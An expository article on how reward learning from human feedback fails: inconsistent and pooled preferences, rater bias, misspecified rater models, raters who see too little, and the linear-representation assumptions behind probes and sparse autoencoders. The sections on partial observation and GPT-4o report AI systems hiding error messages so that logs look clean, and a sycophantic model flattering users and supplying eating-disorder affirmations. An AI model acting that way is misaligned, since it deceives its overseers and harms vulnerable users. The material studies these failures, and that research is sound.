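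A more capable network does not solve this. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of a reward model's loss is the sum of two terms. The first comes from treating different responses as identical, and a richer internal representation reduces it. The second comes from preferences that no single scale can fit, and it tends to grow with a richer representation because the network can distinguish the responses that form a cycle.

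They measured both terms on human ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they let the representation distinguish more items, the first term fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Each person's joke ratings or sushi rankings are transitive by construction, so the inconsistency in those datasets must come from pooling different people's preferences.

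### Tests of transitivity

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed a test of whether one score per item can explain a set of results. The test finds the best-fitting scores, adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed margins, and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce. It is stricter than looking for cycles, because margins can fail to add up even when there are no cycles. It was also far more sensitive in a simulation with 30 items, detecting a violation 82% of the time, compared with 8% for a standard test from 1940 that counts cycles. Finding no violation with the older test is therefore weak evidence that a single scale fits.

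The test rejected a single scale of team strength in each of the nine seasons of American professional basketball that Singh and Davidov used as real data. Because these data are about basketball, their findings don't cover people's preferences or models used as raters.

The test statistic is always zero when the compared pairs contain no closed loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Typical reward-modelling data has no such loops, so the test could not detect a failure of the assumption, however severe.

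In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used seven open-weight language models as raters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice, and comparing city populations and isotope half-lives. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders.

Chawla and colleagues test a condition that holds for any theory with one score per item and independent, identically distributed errors. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, a 70% win rate for A over C violates the condition. The models violated it by more than chance allows in nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained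 significant in all of those combinations when the wording and order were held fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A developer who replaces a crowd of human raters with one language model therefore doesn't get a single consistent scale. The models were also inconsistent about city populations, so the inconsistency need not come from conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to rank Denver third of 50 cities on some occasions and 41st on others, which looks more like confusion about a fact.

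### Proposed repairs and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a fix, distributional preference learning, that gives each response a range of possible utilities. One version of the network outputs a mean and a spread, and another outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. The spread is meant to represent disagreement, so it should not vanish as more data is collected.

They tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. The criterion was usually clear from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data using the other criterion. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher.

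| Reward model | Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the low end of its range | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one until Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their range, which penalises any response that might be very bad by one of the criteria. This change improved the results substantially and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points, but the choice of 1% is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the data. The method also treats the utilities of two responses as independent draws, although the same rater judges both.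 Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the method recovers the true range of opinion.

The method is perhaps more useful as a warning. In the version with a mean and a spread, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A developer could tell from this drop that the input was missing something, without knowing what.

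Chawla and colleagues instead fit several complete rankings and assume that each choice follows one of them, picked at random. This usually predicted the language models' unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking. In human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, they attributed 59% of choices to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors and executives, and 15% to one that is harder to interpret. This is evidence about people, but it comes from a fitted model, not a test of transitivity. The approach needs many comparisons of the same items, and correlated errors can show up as separate rankings. The developer must still decide which ranking the language model should follow.

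Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the usual score and add a term that can represent cyclic preferences. The network computes a short vector for each response, and combining two vectors gives a number that changes sign when the responses swap places. The network reads each response once, so comparing 100 responses takes 100 readings, while a model that reads them in pairs would need 4,950. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the extra term improved a reward model with two billion parameters by a modest 1.23%. When preferences are cyclic, there is no highest-scoring response to aim for, so Huang and colleagues have to replace the last step of RLHF with a form of Nash learning in which the model competes against itself.

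Nash learning also has drawbacks. It needs a model of preferences between paired responses, and it gives developers no single score to inspect. In the three-way cycle above, it would produce each response a third of the time. In the example with the 80% majority, it would also choose A whenever A wins most comparisons, because its guarantee limits the loss from missing information but does not recover that information.

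Other researchers would change the data. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), the voters are principles such as helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, each modelled as a direction in a space of responses. Earlier work showed that the best linear reward model can violate Pareto optimality, the axiom that if every voter prefers one option to another, that option should rank higher. A response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible polynomial models can fail in the same way. They also prove that broad classes of training methods satisfy the axioms in the limit if the data covers the space of responses evenly. To get such coverage, developers would have to pay for comparisons of many responses that their model would rarely write.

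Uniform coverage would still not show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical utilities by least squares would recover the average utility, but raters would have to supply those numbers on a common scale instead of choosing between options. An easier step is to record which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues' limit on every method applies when each user supplies one comparison, and they note that a more complex rule might use patterns across several answers from the same user. RLHF and Nash learning, as they define them, ignore those patterns.

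## What reward learning infers from raters who err or see too little

A single rater with stable preferences can also mislead a reward model by making mistakes, and how much harm this does depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose a correct but cautious answer is worth one point more than a wrong but confident one. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the correct answer 73.1% of the time. If tiredness makes the rater choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, the rate falls to 68.5%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 points, which is smaller but still favors the correct answer.

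Now suppose the rater is alert, but a confident tone makes any answer seem 1.5 points better than it is. The correct answer then seems half a point worse than the confident wrong one and wins only 37.8% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher. More comparisons would add evidence for this ranking. The formula allows for random errors but not for bias, so training treats a consistent mistake as a preference.

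### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

A developer cannot learn both a rater's biases and the rater's values from the same data without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions, errors included. An observer sees only the actions. The proof assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

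A chess player who leaves a queen undefended may want to win and have overlooked the threat, or may want to lose and be playing well. For any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into behaviour, that produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, there is a reward that fits the evidence under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

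When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and chooses the worst action every time.

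Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is such a description plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation must also specify how the behaviour departs from what the person wants. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language. They also argue that sensible explanations are longer, but they do not prove this because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

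"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program that describes them. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a rater who likes true answers and picks them from one who likes false answers but always chooses against that preference.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are normal, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. Boltzmann rationality is an assumption of this kind in reward learning, because it excludes a rater who tends to choose the options they value less.

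### How wrong the assumed rater can be

The most precise results on errors in this assumption come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions over time instead of from comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard is that the inferred reward recommends the same best behaviour as the true reward. The stronger is that it ranks all possible behaviours in the same order. For a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality, they obtained these results:

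| How the real person differs from the assumed one | Same best behaviour? | Same full ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| More or less noisy, by the same amount in every situation | Yes | Yes |
| Makes errors of another kind, but the best action is always the most likely | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Sometimes takes a worse action more often than the best one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Discounts future rewards at a different rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
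| Has different beliefs about where actions lead | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it multiplies every difference in value by the same number. This does not hold for a rater who is more careful with code than with poetry, since their noise level varies. A rater swayed by a confident tone belongs in the third row. Boltzmann rationality is still a fairly forgiving assumption compared with assuming that people always act optimally, which tolerates no errors at all, even by the weaker standard.

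*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all behaviours identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. The paper proves that any error in the discount rate or in where actions are assumed to lead, however small, rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5. This disproved Skalse and Abate's 2023 presumption that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to a slightly wrong ordering.

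A reward function can contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Suppose it gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person values the next step at 99% of the present one, the two cancel and have no effect on behaviour, so an algorithm that assumes this rate can't determine from behaviour whether the reward contains them. If the real rate is 98%, entering the room is worth a net 10 points, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. Discounting plays no part when a rater compares two finished answers, so this problem does not carry over directly to ordinary RLHF.

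Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach both a pessimistic and an optimistic conclusion. The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. It states that a person can be as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, yet lead the learner to a reward whose squared error is more than half the squared width of the range of possible rewards. (Hong and colleagues call such errors arbitrarily large, but they cannot exceed that range.)

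In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers but is obsessed with a tiny interval around the number they chose. The interval is so narrow that the person would hardly ever pick from it, so the obsession barely changes their overall behaviour. The theorem depends on placing the bias exactly where the data happen to be.

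The optimistic theorem averages over the datasets that a person might produce:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and c measures how sharply the likelihood of an action curves as the reward changes. With c equal to 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, or a typical error of about 0.14. The theorem requires that only one reward fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising some part of the reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, because going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between.

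These theorems are compatible because the pessimistic ones concern the worst case, while the optimistic one concerns the average for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their goals. Requiring a single best-fitting reward also excludes the payments that cancel out in the room example. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this requirement, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds.

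The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose a rater prefers honest answers by 0.01 points and would pick them 50.25% of the time, but a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%. Reward learning then infers a preference of 0.01 points for dishonest answers. This error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, which is the distance between the two rewards, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the order is reversed. The more relevant measure depends on how the developer uses the reward. Such a small gap would hardly affect a model trained under a strong drift penalty, but a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring response would get the dishonest one every time.

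Hong and colleagues found experimental support for the optimistic view. They simulated biases such as short-sightedness and collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward improved steadily as the learner's model of the player became more accurate. But the learner inferred only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weak evidence about a reward model with billions of weights, which can fit the same choices in many more ways.

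### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can reason well and still choose badly because of missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent tries to install graphics software and fails. One version of the agent leaves the error message in the log. Another discards error messages, so its log looks clean. The rater, who sees only the log, prefers the second version.

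Suppose the rater values an untouched system at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5, and a failure with a hidden error at −6. A clean log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the clean log has an expected value of −0.6, and the rater prefers it to the log with the visible error 98.8% of the time. The rater usually prefers the log with the visible error only if they are more than 83% sure that the clean log hides a failure.

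This rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, applied to what they believe happened, so a test of the formula's fit would find nothing wrong.

Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and prove that, with unlimited data, standard RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the rater on average. If that policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal one does not look best, then the favoured policy has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Neither requires the agent to intend anything, and DPO has the same problem.

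More suspicious raters would reduce the first fault but could cause the second. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. RLHF then trains the agent to print a long log, which the rater dislikes reading, because the log proves that the agent did the work.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate answers and programs.

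### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

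The model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one was likely to share the bias of the new reward signal. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

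The only warning came from expert testers who chatted with the model before release, some of whom said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, a decision it later called wrong. Complaints followed quickly. In one test, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

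In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If so, part of the problem was that raters saw too little, since someone who rates a reply immediately can't yet know how the advice will turn out. The evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence that something went wrong, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no figure for how much more often users reward agreement. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, which should catch this bias but not one that nobody has thought to test for.

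### Modelling what the rater believes

If developers knew what raters believed, they could match each judgement to the behaviour the rater had in mind. Lang and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a method given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was consistent with more than one reward.

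The reward can remain uncertain even when the rater's beliefs are known exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices provide information only about the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with suppressed errors fits the choices as well as the true one does, provided it lowers the value of success without suppression enough to keep that average the same.

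That method requires a probability for every possible sequence of events, which no real rater could supply. Lang and Forré propose describing beliefs by features instead. In one example, a rater judges code by whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter, and even a reward function that favors them fits the feedback perfectly.

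A learner can correct for a vulnerability the rater missed if the rater also scores a program with an obvious one. Suppose two programs both work and both have a vulnerability, but the rater notices only the one in the second program and scores the programs 2 and −3. A learner that knows what the rater noticed can infer that working code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, and can correct the first score to −3. This works even if the rater keeps making the mistake, as long as the learner knows about it.

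Lang and Forré give Λ(ker E ∩ V) as a general formula for the remaining ambiguity. V is the set of feature weights that the developer considers possible. E converts weights into the rater's scores, using the features the rater perceives, and Λ converts weights into true values, using the features actually present. The term ker E contains every change in the weights that leaves all the rater's scores the same. The formula gives the effect on the true values of each such change that V allows. If none would alter the true values, the feedback determines them completely.

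Nobody has a complete list of the features that raters care about. Lang and Forré suggest, but have not tested, using a capable language model's activations instead, perhaps with a prompt telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator. This would work only if a linear map could translate the activations into the rater's concepts and beliefs, and they cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that such maps exist. Their remedy for a doubtful assumption about raters therefore depends on an assumption about how networks represent concepts.

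## The assumption that concepts are sparse directions in a network

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders, like Lang and Forré's remedy, depend on ideas about how networks store concepts. Researchers group these ideas under the name "linear representation hypothesis". In this field, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The usual form of the hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

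### Word arithmetic, sparse coding and superposition

In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues studied networks that represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen", as if the space contained a direction for gender. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

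The idea that only a few features are active at once has roots in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that rebuilt patches of natural photographs by adding a few entries from a learned dictionary, a method known as sparse coding. The learned entries resembled short edges at various angles, which many cells in the visual cortex also respond to.

Researchers who hoped to find one feature per neuron in language models were mostly disappointed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because of what they called superposition. If features are rarely active, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by giving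 them nearly perpendicular directions. These directions overlap slightly, so each active feature looks like faint activity in the others, an effect called interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* used tiny networks to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, each input consisted of 20 features of decreasing importance, which the network had to compress into five numbers and then rebuild. The network's last step, called a ReLU, replaced negative numbers with zero. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first by placing pairs in opposite directions along one line. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never stored more than five.

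*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the simplest such pair, in which one feature adds 1 to a single number and the other subtracts 1. A positive result means the first feature is present, and a negative result means the second is. This readout fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, the readout explains 99% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are.

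Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence of superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as representing features in overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover them.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

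Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, give a formal version of the hypothesis:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_p d_p

Here x is an activation of m numbers, each d is a direction of length one, and each z is the strength of a feature. There are p directions, with p much larger than m, and any two overlap only slightly. At most k of the strengths are nonzero, with k much smaller than p. This formula and the tools built on it involve five claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

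| Claim | How it could fail | Tools that need it |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives the feature's strength | Two features share one line in opposite directions, as in the example above | Linear probes; sparse autoencoders, which add a threshold |
| Features combine by addition | Praise and sarcasm together produce a pattern that is not the sum of the two | Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders |
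| Each feature takes one direction | The days of the week lie on a circle | Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders |
| Few features are active at once | A dense legal clause activates thousands | Sparse autoencoders, and probes on layers with many overlapping features |
| Features occur independently | "Paris" and "France" tend to appear together | Sparse autoencoders |

A probe therefore relies on less of the hypothesis than a sparse autoencoder does, because it only requires one feature to be readable, however the network represents the others.

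*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 3 produces the activation (5, 3). To read "cat" without also picking up "happy", a probe must subtract the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). If a developer steered the model by adding this direction to the activation, the result would be (6, 2), which raises the cat strength to 4 but also unintentionally lowers the happy strength to 2.

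Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the same distinction by rescaling activations. If an engineer doubles the same entry in every activation vector and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the model behaves exactly as before. To keep working as before, a steering vector's matching entry must double, while a probe's matching weight must halve. A developer therefore cannot assume that a vector that works as one will work as the other, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

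### Why sparsity matters

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For random directions in m dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/m. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a medium-sized language model, a typical cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose a probe measures one feature along that feature's own direction while k other features are active, each with strength 1. Each of the others adds its overlap with that direction to the probe's score. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so their total typically has size √(k/m). The feature itself adds 1 when it is present, so a natural rule is to report it whenever the score exceeds 0.5.

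| Other features active | Typical interference | How often the probe reports an absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | Almost never |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

Inactive features cause no interference, so the total number of features doesn't appear in this calculation, but it matters for a tool that looks for all of them at once. With a million possible features and 100 active, an error rate of 0.07% produces about 700 false reports alongside the 100 true ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false reports to about one but makes the tool miss five or six of the active features.

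The square root also depends on the overlaps being unrelated. If 100 features that tend to appear together all overlapped the probe by +0.016, the interference would be 1.6, more than the feature's own contribution. Training may prevent this, or even make overlap useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026) studies networks in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another. Either way, random directions only roughly approximate those in a trained network.

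### How many features a layer can store

Mathematicians had already studied how to recover many features from few numbers, under the name compressed sensing. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that a long list of numbers can be recovered exactly from a much shorter list of measurements if most of its entries are zero. With p features and at most k active, a width of k × log(p/k) is enough, up to a constant factor. Recovery means searching all the lists that match the measurements for the one whose entries have the smallest total size. Neither a linear probe nor a single layer of a network can carry out this search.

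Garg and colleagues calculated how much width is needed to read features linearly instead of by compressed sensing. For p features with at most k active at once, a width of about k² × log p is enough, and any design needs at least about (k²/log k) × log(p/k), both up to constants. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for compressed sensing but nearly quadruples the width needed for linear reading. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't improve this limit substantially. For a fixed k, however, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with width, which supports the superposition hypothesis.

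The guarantee is weaker at realistic sizes. Garg and colleagues' construction uses random directions and keeps every error below ε if the width is about 4k² × ln p / ε², where p is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For a million features and an error below 0.5, a width of 4,096 allows only four active features. Allowing 100 would take about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own neuron.

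The earlier table looks much better because it describes a typical combination of active features, while the guarantee covers every combination. The typical case may be enough for a developer who uses a probe to summarise ordinary text, but the worst case matters more when the probe guards against attackers, who can search for texts whose features interfere with it.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about tasks such as detecting which pairs of features are both present. A layer of width m can store exponentially many answers. But if a network has fixed depth and precision and can be set up for any task of this kind, it can compute at most about m²/log m of them.

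These bounds concern how many features could fit in a network, not how many a trained model contains. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the actual number from how evenly a sparse autoencoder uses its dictionary. In toy models, this estimate correlates strongly (0.94) with the true number. Nobody knows the true number in a real language model, and using a sparse autoencoder to estimate it already means assuming much of the hypothesis that concepts are sparse directions.

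### Inside a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover both the features' directions and their strengths from activations alone. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(Ux + b), then x̂ = Dz + c

where x is the activation, z lists the strengths of the dictionary entries, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights U and D and the biases b and c to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_p)

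Each part carries an assumption:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation for each dictionary entry, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. This assumes that a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to detect a feature. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.
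2. The sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero, on the assumption that few features are active. The basic version penalises the total strength, with λ controlling how severely. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, which also assumes that every token has about the same number of active features.
3. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results. This assumes that features combine by addition and take one direction each.
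4. The squared error in the loss treats a direction as important if activations vary a lot along it, whether or not this affects what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder that devoted 593 entries to a cluster around one such direction, although disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output.

The sparsity penalty is needed because accurate rebuilding alone doesn't determine the features. Suppose an activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has a horizontal entry (1, 0), a vertical entry (0, 1) and a diagonal entry (0.6, 0.8). The horizontal and vertical entries together rebuild the activation perfectly with a total strength of 2.8. The diagonal entry does so by itself with a strength of 2, so it gets a smaller penalty.

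That choice is correct if the network has a diagonal feature. But the diagonal entry would also give the lower loss if the network had only a horizontal and a vertical feature that often appeared together in this proportion. If the two features occurred independently and in varying amounts, a diagonal entry would seldom fit, and training would be less likely to produce one. The method therefore works best when features are independent, though the formula for the hypothesis doesn't require independence.

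The loss also treats neighbouring tokens as unrelated, because it adds up a separate penalty for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged, even though neighbouring patches often show the same object. They added a term that takes account of neighbours and tested it on artificial data with known features. The new term improved recovery of those features in 288 of 300 settings, which suggests that the independence assumption makes features harder to recover, at least for images.

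Developers choose the size of the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. A later dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active. According to the release notes for Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, 30 million entries would not establish that a model has 30 million features, since many entries probably overlap.

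### The evidence that made the hypothesis attractive

The assumption appealed to researchers partly for theoretical reasons. Elhage and colleagues argued that directions are a natural format for storing information because linear operations make up most of a network's computation. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

An experiment with the board game Othello at first seemed to contradict this assumption. Researchers trained a network on game records and tested whether its activations encoded the board. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it apparently represents pieces as "mine" and "yours"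 rather than black and white.

Sparse autoencoders added evidence for this assumption by finding features that nobody had chosen in advance. Bricken and colleagues found many features that responded to recognisable properties of text. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it turned the model's answers towards the bridge. This is stronger evidence than a readable label because it shows that the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour.

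However, success with one feature is only weak evidence that the assumption holds for others. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Relations tended to be linear when the two names often appeared together in the training data. If this pattern is general, the best-known examples may make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, since researchers tend to test familiar features.

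### The dispute over what the hypothesis is

The Othello result can also be read as a problem for the hypothesis. When black and white failed the test, the researchers changed the feature and kept the hypothesis. The probe's accuracy confirmed that the new feature was a good one, but if researchers may always look for another feature, no failed test can count against the hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Curved representations, such as the circle of weekdays, contradict the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and most papers implicitly use it. By the end of 2025, 612 papers had used the term, up from five at the end of 2022. Lee and colleagues list dozens that rely on the hypothesis to justify a method, but only two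 that test it statistically.

Researchers also disagree about what the hypothesis includes. Costa and colleagues' version requires the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular, and they argue that reliable linear reading depends on this. Garg and colleagues prove that features can be read linearly even when their directions are almost parallel, provided that each probe's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features. This requires long vectors. If all the vectors have a length close to one, the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular after all. Finding two similar directions in a real network therefore doesn't establish that its features are not linearly readable.

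Yao and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. They cite a well-known study of refusal, in which researchers estimated one vector and used it in two ways. Adding the vector to activations made a model refuse more, and the vector's length affected the result. Removing the activations' component along the vector made the model refuse less, and this result depended only on the line the vector lay on. The researchers reported both results as evidence for a single refusal direction, but the results support different claims.

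Lee and colleagues propose a definition that an experiment could refute. A researcher must name the model, the layer, the feature, the set of texts and an acceptable error. The feature counts as linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activation, plus a constant, predicts it within that error on average. That the model uses the feature is a separate claim, and testing it requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

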